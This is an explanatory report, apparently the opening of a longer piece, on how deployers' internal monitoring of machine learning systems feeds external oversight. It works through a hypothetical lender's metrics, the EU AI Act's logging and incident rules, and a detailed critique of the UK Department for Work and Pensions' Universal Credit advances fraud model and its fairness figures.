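# How deployers' internal monitoring of machine learning systems can serve external oversight

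## What deployers measure and how outsiders come to see it

Organisations that run machine learning systems on real people, cases or tasks usually track how those systems behave. A bank counts how often its credit model is wrong, and a hospital counts the alarms its software raises. The organisation running a system is its deployer, or operator, whether or not it also built the system. Internal monitoring is what the deployer measures about the running system for its own management. The resulting logs, metrics, analyses and reports become operator-generated evidence once somebody outside the organisation uses them. External oversight is scrutiny by people the deployer does not control, such as auditors, regulators, courts, legislatures, researchers, journalists and the people affected by the system.

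Outsiders rely on this evidence because they can rarely produce their own. A rejected loan applicant sees one decision. A regulator can test a bank with made-up applications, but only the bank holds the record of how it handled real ones. However, the bank collected its figures to run a business, and it often chooses which ones to disclose. The next eight cases describe how outsiders worked with such figures: a British benefits fraud model, Meta's housing advertisements, hiring tools in New York City, sepsis alerts in hospitals, driverless cars, large online platforms in the European Union, company records in court, and AI developers' monitoring of their own agents. After the cases, the report covers methods for verifying what an operator supplies.

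### One lender's monitoring

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A model scores each application for the chance that the applicant cannot afford the loan, and flags those that score above a threshold. A loan officer checks every flagged application in full against payslips and bank statements, and records whether the flag was correct. Unflagged applications proceed without this check.

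For every application, the software logs the time, the model version, the income and debts entered, the score and the threshold in force that day. The officer's finding comes days later and is stored in a different system, so someone has to join the two records. Every later figure depends on this step, because a case that can't be matched drops out of the count. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists logs scattered across separate systems among the obstacles practitioners face. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It concentrates on generative AI, but most of the obstacles would be familiar to a lender.

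The lender computes its metrics from the joined records. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be right. The model flags 500 applications and the officers confirm 200, so precision is 40 per cent. The manager of the checking team reads this figure every week, because checking the 300 mistaken flags takes up the team's time. If precision falls, the manager can raise the threshold, which produces fewer flags and usually a higher share of correct ones, but lets more bad applications through.

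The lender has to wait for the officers before it can calculate precision. The correct answer against which it scores the model's output, known as the ground truth, is often late, expensive or missing once a system is in use. Rao and colleagues found this complaint both in the literature and among workshop participants. The lender therefore also watches for drift, a change in the applications coming in compared with those on which the developers built the model, because it can see drift the same day. Lenders often summarise drift with the population stability index, which is the sum of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over all categories of applicant, where *e* is a category's old share and *a* is its new share. If the self-employed grow from 10 to 20 per cent of applicants, the index is 0.069 for the self-employed plus 0.012 for everybody else, or 0.081. A customary warning level is 0.1, so the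 share of self-employed applicants could double without setting off an alarm. An alarm would show only that the model was now scoring people unlike those it had learned from, not that it had got worse, and the data scientists would have to decide whether to retrain it.

Other measurements go to different readers. Engineers watch for crashes and slow responses and decide when to return to an earlier version. A risk committee sees a quarterly summary, which may compare groups of applicants, and decides whether the lender should keep using the model. When something goes visibly wrong, staff open an incident record and look for the cause.

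The lender records each of these numbers to help its own staff make a decision. An applicant may lose a house because a mistaken flag holds up a loan for two weeks, but the log doesn't record that loss. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with the law, and its large-scale effects on people. Nearly everything on the lender's dashboards falls under the first two. Workshop participants called part of this problem the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data already exist.

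Automated monitoring also misses failures it is meant to catch. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent and automated monitors reported the rest. The proportion in lending could be quite different, but the evidence should include complaints from applicants and remarks from loan officers, which an outsider who receives only the dashboards will not see.

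### The cases nobody checked

The manager knows that 200 flags were right, but it is much harder to tell how many bad applications the model let through, because no officer looked at the other 9,500. Statisticians call this problem "selective labels", meaning that people learn the correct answer only for the cases the system picked out. The reverse happens in lending, where an applicant the lender turns down never gets the chance to repay, so the lender cannot find out whether the refusal was a mistake.

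A control sample avoids this difficulty. The lender randomly selects 100 of the 9,500 unflagged applications, and officers check them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. They find 2 applicants who cannot afford their loans.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 500 | 9,500 |
| Checked in full | 500 | 100, drawn at random |
| Bad applications found | 200 | 2 |
| Bad applications, estimated total | 200 | 190 |

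At a rate of 2 in 100, the 9,500 applications would include about 190 bad ones. Adding the 200 that the model caught gives about 390 bad applications for the month, so the model's recall, the share of bad applications it caught, was an estimated 51 per cent. This scaling-up works only because the 100 applications were chosen at random. If the officers had picked ones that looked suspicious, the 2 per cent rate would apply only to suspicious-looking applications.

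The figure of 190 is much less certain than it looks. With 2 finds in 100, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.0 per cent, which across 9,500 applications means anywhere from 23 to about 670 missed. The model could therefore be catching nine in ten bad applications or fewer than one in four. Even finding no bad applications in a sample of 100 would be compatible with a rate of nearly 3 per cent, or some 280 missed. A sample of 1,000 with 20 finds would give the same estimate of 190 but narrow the range to roughly 115 to 290, putting recall between about 41 and 63 per cent. But 1,000 extra checks are twice the officers' normal monthly load, and most would be spent on sound applications, which gives a manager reason to keep the sample small or do without one.

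An outsider who gets only one headline number should be particularly wary if it is accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classified correctly. When bad cases are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how rare they are. On the estimates above, the lender's model is right about 200 flagged and 9,310 unflagged applications, for an accuracy of 95.1 per cent. A model that never flagged anything would be right about all 9,610 good applications and score 96.1 per cent.

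Selective labels can also make a model repeat its mistakes. If the lender retrains the model using only the officers' findings on flagged applications, the new version has no labels for the kinds of applicant that the old one didn't flag, and it probably won't flag them either. The random sample is therefore useful for training as well as for counting.

### Comparing groups

Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants are under 30 and 6,000 are older. The model flags 260 of the younger applicants, or 6.5 per cent, and 240 of the older ones, or 4 per cent. The relative likelihood is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group. Here it is 6.5 divided by 4, or 1.63, so a younger applicant is about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as an older one.

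The most common standard for judging whether a ratio such as 1.63 is large is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. As a rule of thumb, it treats a ratio between groups below 0.80 as a disparity large enough to matter. For an unwelcome outcome, such as being flagged, the equivalent limit is the inverse, 1.25, and the lender's 1.63 is well above it. The result changes if the lender instead compares the shares of applicants who were not flagged. These are 93.5 per cent of younger applicants and 96 per cent of older ones, a ratio of 0.97, which is well within the rule. Both ratios come from the same four counts. A lender that wished to look good could publish the 0.97 without stating anything false, and a reader would need the counts to discover the larger disparity.

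A gap in flags may have an innocent explanation, such as younger applicants more often asking for loans they cannot afford. Suppose the officers confirm 78 of the 260 flags on younger applicants (30 per cent) and 122 of the 240 on older ones (51 per cent). Then 182 younger applicants, or 4.6 per cent of their group, received a mistaken flag, against 118 older applicants, or 2.0 per cent. Younger applicants were therefore 2.3 times as likely to receive a mistaken flag. This ratio is higher than the ratio for all flags, which counts against the innocent explanation but does not quite rule it out, because the comparison leaves out the bad applications that the model missed in each group. The control sample is too small to supply that information, since it would contain about 40 younger and 60 older applicants and reveal only 2 missed bad applications in total.

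Ratios for small groups can change sharply with a single case. If a model flags 2 of 20 applicants from a minority group, their rate is 10 per cent, which is 2.5 times the rate in a comparison group flagged at 4 per cent. With one fewer flag, the ratio would be 1.25. The four-fifths rule does not adjust for this instability, so a careful analyst reports a confidence interval, or at least the number of cases, beside the ratio.

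### How the figures leave the organisation

The lender's measurements can reach outsiders by several routes, which differ mainly in who decides what leaves.

| Route | Who decides what leaves | What might leave the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal reporting duty | The law sets the contents; the lender judges whether an event qualifies | An incident report or a periodic return |
| Regulator's demand | The regulator, within its legal powers | Documents, extracts from the logs, sometimes access to the system |
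| Contracted audit | The lender and the auditor, in their contract | The auditor's report, while the underlying data stay private |
| Freedom of information | A public body, applying the exemptions in the law | Only what a public authority already holds about a private lender |
| Court disclosure | The judge, on the request of the parties | Internal emails, analyses and data, often under a confidentiality order |
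| Voluntary publication | The lender | A summary or a selection of totals |
| Leak | An insider | Whatever that person could copy, often without its context |

The form of the evidence matters as much as the route. With a written summary, such as a statement that the model performs well and that a review found no unfair bias, a reader can do little more than compare the claims with later events. With totals, such as the counts in the sections above, a reader can recompute precision, try both versions of the age ratio and notice that a control sample of 100 is small, but can't investigate a new question. With record-level data, meaning one row per application, a researcher can regroup the cases by region or income, look at young self-employed applicants separately and see what a different threshold would have done. However, the researcher still sees only the rows that the lender extracted,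 and the column marked "confirmed" still holds the opinions of the lender's officers. Direct access to the system allows the most scrutiny, because an outsider can query the logs, submit test applications and find things that nobody at the lender thought to extract.

Two further properties, monitoring coverage and redaction, apply to every form. Monitoring coverage is the share of a system's activity that the deployer's monitoring examines. The lender logs all 10,000 applications, but its officers establish the ground truth for only 600, so its coverage is 100 per cent for scores and 6 per cent for correctness. Redaction is the removal of material from a document before outsiders or the public see it. Outsiders can tell that a redacted report is missing something, but they may not notice low coverage unless the deployer states it.

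Deployers have both legitimate and self-serving reasons for withholding monitoring data. The lender's log contains the incomes and debts of thousands of people, and the law may forbid the lender to share them without consent. Rao and colleagues list these privacy constraints alongside trade secrets, fear of legal liability and a lack of incentive to report incidents. Some workshop participants thought certain organisations had reason to keep socially useful information from the public because it would embarrass them. A deployer that refuses to share data on privacy grounds may be sincere and still find the refusal convenient, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each motive contributed.

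### Internal and external audit

An audit is a structured examination of a system against standards set beforehand, and it falls between the lender's everyday monitoring and an outsider's scrutiny. The organisation's own staff conduct internal audits, while outsiders such as an accountancy firm, a regulator, a university group or a newspaper conduct external ones.

The best-known early design for an internal audit of AI is in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. External audits had already embarrassed several companies. One had found that commercial facial analysis systems had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. But such audits usually came after the harm, and the auditors could see only a model's outputs, because companies treated training data and intermediate versions as trade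 secrets. Raji and colleagues proposed that a dedicated team of employees examine a product throughout its development, with the power to recommend dropping it. They borrowed from industries such as medical devices, where US law requires manufacturers to keep a file documenting each stage of a product's design and the risks considered. Every stage of their audit also produces documents, which they expected third parties could later use in their own audits.

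That expectation has held up only in part. According to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, internal audit teams seldom share their results with outsiders, who do not regard the audits as independent, partly because each organisation conducts them in its own way. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. The description of outsiders as people who see only outputs is also less accurate than it once was. It fits a journalist or an academic with no legal power to demand more, but fits a court or an inspecting regulator much less well.

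In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) weigh the remaining trade-off between an internal reviewer's conflicts of interest and the risk that an outside reviewer lacks critical data. They also distinguish an audit, which looks mainly at a system's results, from assurance, which also examines the process behind them. For the lender, an auditor would recompute the 40 per cent precision, while an assurance reviewer would also ask the loan officers how they decide that a flag is right. If officers tend to confirm whatever the model flags, the 40 per cent is too high, and recalculating it would not reveal the error.

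The line between insiders and outsiders is not sharp. Kim and colleagues count as a third party anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, might include someone from another department of the same lender. An audit firm that the lender hires is a separate company, but the lender pays it and agrees the scope of its work. Both kinds of auditor also depend on what the lender chose to record. Verma and colleagues include documentation, traceable data and access to logs in their definition of auditability. If the log leaves out the threshold in force on the day, no auditor can later reconstruct why one application was flagged and a similar one was not.

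### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires part of this monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the work between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 extends this duty to deployers. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a law firm's copy of the provision, deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be short for a lender, since many loans go bad only after a year or two. By then, a lender that kept its logs only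 for the minimum period would have deleted the scores it needed to compare with loan outcomes.

Article 26 also obliges deployers to monitor the system in operation, following the provider's instructions. A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as having fulfilled this duty. Article 72 obliges the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, according to a written monitoring plan. The Commission was going to lay down a binding template for these plans, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more flexibility but will probably make it harder for a regulator to compare plans across lenders.

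Article 73 governs the reporting of serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. The provider must report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it.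 The first report may be incomplete. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that draft guidance from the Commission would also stop providers from altering the system during the investigation in ways that could affect later analysis without telling the authorities.

Little of what the lender measures would trigger such a report. Precision could fall from 40 to 20 per cent, or the number of missed applications could double, without causing a serious incident as the Act defines it. A relative likelihood of 2.3 for mistaken flags might point to unlawful discrimination, but someone at the lender would first have to conclude that their own employer had broken the law. The definition also excludes near misses.

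The logs and monitoring plans do not become public, and the European Union's AI Act gives access mainly to authorities. Under the amended Article 77, a body that enforces fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can request documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and can order the operator to give access to the system, explain it and retain data. According to the summary in the Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must tell the people whom a system assesses that they are subject to an AI-assisted decision, but this does not entitle them to the log.

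Comparisons between ethnic groups are also difficult because EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. The new Article 4a allows deployers to process such data, exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, the deployer must not give any other party access to the data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. A lender that relied on this article could calculate a relative likelihood by ethnicity, and an outside auditor would see the ratio but not the individual records behind it.

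Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union has postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, employment and education according to the National Law Review, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. However, those articles bind providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only on the later dates, so on a plain reading the articles have nothing to apply to before then.

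The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduced its model in 2025 and left the design alone could therefore run it past December 2027 without any logging duty under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

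## A British benefits fraud model and the department's own fairness analysis

The EU's AI Act does not cover the UK Department for Work and Pensions when it checks British benefit claims. Outsiders who wanted to know how the department monitors its fraud model had to rely on freedom of information law and pressure from Parliament, and they waited three years for usable figures.

The model checks requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. A new claimant normally waits about five weeks for the first payment. Anyone who cannot manage until then can ask for an advance worth up to the expected first payment and repay it later. In the year to March 2025 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each on average.

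### How the model scores a request

By the end of 2019 the department had identified nearly 98,000 suspected cases of advances fraud, worth between £98 million and £147 million. For a time claimants had to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance, but these stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and fraud rose. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that the department has used a machine learning model to flag suspicious requests since May 2022.

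The Department for Work and Pensions trained the model on past claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be fraudulent or not, according to its *DWP Data Protection Impact Assessment*, a form setting out the risks of using personal data. For each new request for an advance, the model uses data from the claim to calculate a probability of fraud. If the probability is above a threshold, the system pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker, who reviews the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. A refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying benefit claim.

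Caseworkers do not see the score, and nobody tells them whether a referral came from the model. The department also sends them a random selection of requests that the model rated low risk. This control sample discourages caseworkers from assuming that every referral is suspicious and gives the department some idea of what the model misses.

The caseworkers' decisions go back into the model as training data, so the department has to keep reassessing whether the model is fair. The Equality Act 2010 also gives it a legal reason to do so, because public bodies must consider how their policies affect people who share any of nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. Age is the only one of the nine that the model uses as an input, because it can affect the size of the advance.

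### From refusal to publication

While trials were still running, a minister told Parliament that the department had no plans to publish the algorithm's workings or the results, saying that fraudsters could use the information. The answer appears in *Universal Credit*, a Parallel Parliament web page of parliamentary exchanges.

Campaigners then turned to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which requires public authorities to give anyone who asks the information they hold, unless an exemption applies. Section 31 exempts information if disclosing it would be likely to hamper the prevention or detection of crime and the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure. A requester who disagrees with a refusal can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. But the Act applies only to existing records, so a requester cannot make the department test for a disparity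 it has never measured.

The department carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024 but did not publish it. In its annual report, it said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the 11-page document under the Act later that year. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that officials had found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic they examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials had redacted the details, so readers could not tell which age groups the model flagged most or whether disabled people were more or less likely to face a mistaken check.

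The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, also put pressure on the department. In January 2025 it recommended that the department share the 2024 results, and in June its members received a private briefing. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, had meanwhile obtained internal documents. Announcing its July 2025 report in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the group complained that the department had gone to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. In the redacted impact assessment, a copy of which is on the Information Commissioner's website, officials acknowledged that the historical training data might contain "socially constructed biases". The list of personal data the model uses is blank, as is part of the explanation of how officials reduced the risk.

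On 17 July 2025 the department published a full set of ratios for the year from April 2024 to March 2025, which showed the ages that the model flags least. It kept using the model after publishing them, which suggests that it had overestimated the danger of disclosure or had come to care more about the criticism. Its earlier argument for secrecy had some merit, because a fraudster who invents a claimant can also invent the claimant's age and would benefit from knowing which ages to choose.

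### The two published measures

The Department for Work and Pensions' analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups on two measures. The first is the share of a group's requests that the model referred to a caseworker. The second is the model's precision for the group, which is the share of those referrals that were correct, meaning that the caseworker refused the advance. The department published only each group's likelihoods relative to the largest group, not the shares themselves. If a claimant had made several requests, analysts picked one at random so that nobody counted twice.

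| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
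| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

A claimant aged 55 to 65 was 2.8 times as likely to be referred as one aged 35 to 44, but the older claimant's referral was 58 per cent as likely to be correct. The department applied the four-fifths rule and called any ratio outside the rule's limits "notable". Every ratio in the table except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals is statistically significantly different from 1.

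The figure of 49.24 needs particular caution because people over 65 made up 0.1 per cent of the cases. The department warned readers about the small sample. People over 65 can normally claim Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a transfer from the older tax credits system.

Officials judged fairness by whether the two ratios agreed. If a group had a higher referral rate and its referrals were also more often correct, as with claimants under 35, they considered the result good, reasoning that the model was referring the group at a rate consistent with how common fraud was in its requests. The results for claimants over 44 and non-UK nationals failed this test. The results for couples and people reporting an illness passed because both of their ratios were below 1.

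This test is flawed because the share of referrals that are correct leaves out everyone the model did not refer, so it does not measure the prevalence of fraud. Suppose one group really does submit twice as many high-risk requests as another, and the model scores both groups accurately. The model would refer the first group twice as often, and roughly the same share of referrals would be correct in each group. The result for non-UK nationals, 2.27 and 0.97, looks much like this, although the department counts it as an inconsistency. To measure prevalence, the department would have to break down its random sample by nationality and age, and the published analysis contains no such breakdown.

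### What an outsider can work out

Multiplying the two published ratios for a group gives the relative rate at which its scored requests were referred and then refused. For non-UK nationals this is 2.27 × 0.97, or 2.20, so their requests were 2.2 times as likely as those of UK nationals to be referred and then refused. For claimants aged 55 to 65 the figure is 1.62.

Most people would probably care more about wrong referrals, in which the model held up an advance that a caseworker went on to approve. Let *r* be the share of 35-to-44-year-olds whom the model referred, and *P* the share of those referrals that were correct. Their rate of wrong referrals is *r*(1 − *P*). For claimants aged 55 to 65, the referral rate is 2.80*r* and the correct share is 0.58*P*, so their rate of wrong referrals is 2.80*r*(1 − 0.58*P*). Dividing one by the other removes *r*:

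relative rate of wrong referrals = 2.80(1 − 0.58*P*) / (1 − *P*)

The result is at least 2.80, its value when *P* is close to zero, and it rises as *P* rises. If half the referrals in the comparison group were correct, it is 3.98. In that case, if the model referred 10 of every 1,000 requests from 35-to-44-year-olds, 5 of them wrongly, it referred about 28 of every 1,000 from the older group, about 20 of them wrongly. An exact figure would require *P*, which the department has not published.

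The same formula gives a surprising result for couples.

| Group | Relative rate of wrong referrals if *P* is 20% | If *P* is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Couples | 0.99 | 1.46 |

The model refers couples less often than single people, but so few referrals of couples are correct that couples may still face more wrong referrals. This happens whenever more than about 21 per cent of referrals of single people are correct. The department called the result for couples good because both ratios were low, but a low chance that a referral is correct is bad for the people referred.

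An outsider can also use the unreliable figure for the over-65s to calculate a limit on the referral rate, even though the department withheld the scale of the model's use from its public records. The model cannot have referred more than 100 per cent of the over-65s. Since they were 49.24 times as likely to be referred as 35-to-44-year-olds, the rate for the younger group was at most 1 in 49.24, or about 2 per cent. The highest rate in any other age band was 2.80 times the rate for 35-to-44-year-olds, so it was at most 5.7 per cent. Overall, the model therefore referred fewer than 6 per cent of the requests it scored.

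### The claim that the model beats a random sample

The department's defence of the model relies heavily on the claim that it is about three times as effective as a control group at finding fraud. The statistical annex gives the figure as 2.9. According to the annex, analysts combined random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", then compared the refusal rate among the model's referrals with the rate in the combined sample.

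Read literally, this is impossible. Suppose the sample contains 100 requests of each kind, and caseworkers refuse 30 of the high-risk ones and none of the low-risk ones. The combined refusal rate is then 30 in 200, or 15 per cent, so the ratio of the high-risk rate to the combined rate is 2. Any refusals among the low-risk requests would lower that ratio. In general, with refusal rates of *p* for high-risk requests and *q* for low-risk ones, the ratio is 2*p*/(*p* + *q*), which cannot exceed 2.

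The department must therefore have done something else. It may have sampled the same fraction of each kind, such as 1 in 100 high-risk requests and 1 in 100 low-risk ones, which would make the sample representative of all requests. Or it may have taken equal numbers of each and reweighted them without saying so. Either method could be sound, and a ratio of 2.9 would be quite plausible. But anyone trying to check the claim needs an accurate description of the method, and the department repeated the comparison in a later transparency record without explaining the weighting.

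If the sample does represent all requests, the 2.9 figure also implies a limit on how much fraud the model can catch. A model that refers 5 per cent of requests, each 2.9 times as likely as average to end in refusal, will find 14.5 per cent of the requests that caseworkers would refuse if they examined every one. Since the model referred fewer than 6 per cent, it found at most about 17 per cent. This need not be a serious fault, because the department has other fraud controls, but "three times more effective" could easily lead a reader to think the model catches a larger share.

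Official figures also allow a rough estimate of how many referrals are correct. The department puts fraud and error on advances at between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, or at most 7.5 per cent of the money paid out. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent and a model were 2.9 times better than chance, at most 22 per cent of its referrals would be correct and the rest would involve legitimate claimants. This calculation treats a share of money as a share of cases and assumes that caseworkers refuse only fraudulent requests, so the true figure could be quite different.

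The estimate of fraud is itself weak. Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior civil servant, told the committee in a letter that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud and inferred the level from wider statistics (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). This is odd, because the model's control sample, properly weighted, ought to provide an estimate. Perhaps the sample is too small, or officials do not consider a caseworker's review rigorous enough.

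Schofield also disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years, through about 7,000 refusals. The department had said the model contributed to a fall of more than half in the estimated scale of the fraud. Its estimates were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so they do not establish that fraud fell. Schofield attributed most of the improvement to the department's controls as a whole. The National Audit Office found that the department cannot separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analytics, so nobody can tell whether the savings cover that cost.

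### Refusals as proof, and the groups nobody could test

All these calculations treat a caseworker's refusal as proof of fraud. Caseworkers no doubt catch many real frauds, but they may also refuse honest claimants who cannot produce a document. If that happens more often to recent immigrants, the data will count some wrong referrals of immigrants as correct, and the 0.97 for non-UK nationals will be too high. Hiding the score from caseworkers prevents them from deferring to the model, but it does not address their own prejudices or differences in how easily people can prove who they are. Because the refusals become training data, the model could also learn to repeat these mistakes.

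The other large gap was missing data on claimants' protected characteristics. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer a set of equality questions. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say", and the response among claimants whom the model referred was below this threshold. The department tested for disparities by age, which it could calculate from dates of birth, but not by race, sex, religion or any other protected characteristic. It also could not examine combinations such as older women.

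A threshold is statistically sound because a ratio based only on the answers may mislead if people who answer differ from those who do not. Fraudsters may also be especially unlikely to fill in an optional form truthfully. But the threshold leaves the department with the least information about discrimination in the areas that might worry the public most. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". This slightly overstates the problem, because the department could question a random sample of referred claimants directly, or publish the incomplete results with a range showing how much the missing answers could change them.

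The department also tested nationality, couple status and reported illness, but insisted that these were not protected characteristics and could not serve as proxies for them. That argument has some merit for couple status and illness, since a couple who claim together may not be married and a reported illness may not legally be a disability. It is much weaker for nationality, because section 9 of the Equality Act defines race as including nationality. A referral ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals therefore bears on a protected characteristic more directly than the department acknowledged.

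### Two readings of the same numbers

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. Its strongest argument is that a person decides every case, so a legitimate claimant who is referred should still receive the money. Among claimants whom the model referred and a caseworker approved, the median delay was one day, the same as for other fraud checks. Requests that no check had referred were typically paid on the same day. Officials also argue that without some way of selecting cases, they would have to demand evidence from everybody.

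The human decision limits the harm but does not remove it. The median wait was one day, so up to half of these claimants may have waited longer, and the department gives no breakdown by age or nationality. People ask for an advance because they are short of money, so even a few days could be hard on them. The National Audit Office added that referred claimants must find and provide more evidence, and that this burden falls disproportionately on the groups the model refers too often, including claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals.

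Big Brother Watch called the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and wanted the department to suspend any tool with unexplained disparities. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, responding to the 2024 analysis, accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach. The ratios best support these criticisms for claimants aged 55 to 65, who are referred more often and whose referrals are less often correct. The support is weaker for people who report an illness, whom the model refers only 37 per cent as often as others. For non-UK nationals, the evidence could support either the critics or the department, depending on how far one trusts the caseworkers.

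Officials accepted that for some groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis. This is hard to reconcile with a finding of minimal concern, unless one believes that almost any disparity is tolerable if a caseworker checks the result.

### Later scrutiny and the promised retraining

In December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published a second document, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It is the model's entry under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires departments to describe the algorithms they use in dealing with the public. According to the entry, the department retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. Officials withheld 17 fields, including the quantity of training data and how often they use the model,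 citing section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act. Selman points out in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), a Civil Service World article, that departments apply the Act's exemptions to these entries, but the public has no right to complain about how they do so equivalent to the one it has with an ordinary information request.

One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), did see more. It protects the rights of European citizens who live in Britain under the Brexit agreements. After hearing concerns that the model discriminated against certain nationalities, the IMA spoke with the department and visited its premises, where officials shared classified information. On 6 August, the IMA announced in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it would take no further action. It was satisfied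 that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model" and that the European citizens it protects were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

The absence of nationality from the inputs does not explain the ratio of 2.27. A model without that input can still refer foreign nationals more often if it uses other details that differ between foreign and British claimants, such as a short history in the benefits system. The IMA may have had better grounds for its conclusion. The published ratio combines all non-UK nationals, and the classified data could have covered European citizens separately, or the IMA may not regard a short delay as a disadvantage. No outsider can check, because the IMA could describe the evidence only in general terms. The IMA also drew assurance from the transparency entry and the National Audit Office's report. The agreement between these sources is weaker support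 than it seems, because the department wrote the entry and the auditors relied on the department's published analysis for their account of the disparities.

In April 2026 Trendall reported that the department would give details of the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. On 3 September the Public Accounts Committee published a letter dated 10 July from the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) about that assessment. The ratios above all predate the promised retraining, so they cannot show whether it worked. To find out, an outsider would need the same two measures for the retrained model, preferably with the underlying counts.

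The department is also testing a model that would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, it intends to keep some selection criteria confidential, again to protect the benefit system, and caseworkers will again make the final decisions.

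## Meta's housing advertisements and a reviewer who recalculated Meta's figures

The Department for Work and Pensions chose its own measures of fairness and did its own calculations. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead negotiated a measure with the US Justice Department for the software that decides which users see housing advertisements. The two agreed on numerical targets, and the Justice Department approved an outside firm to recalculate the results.

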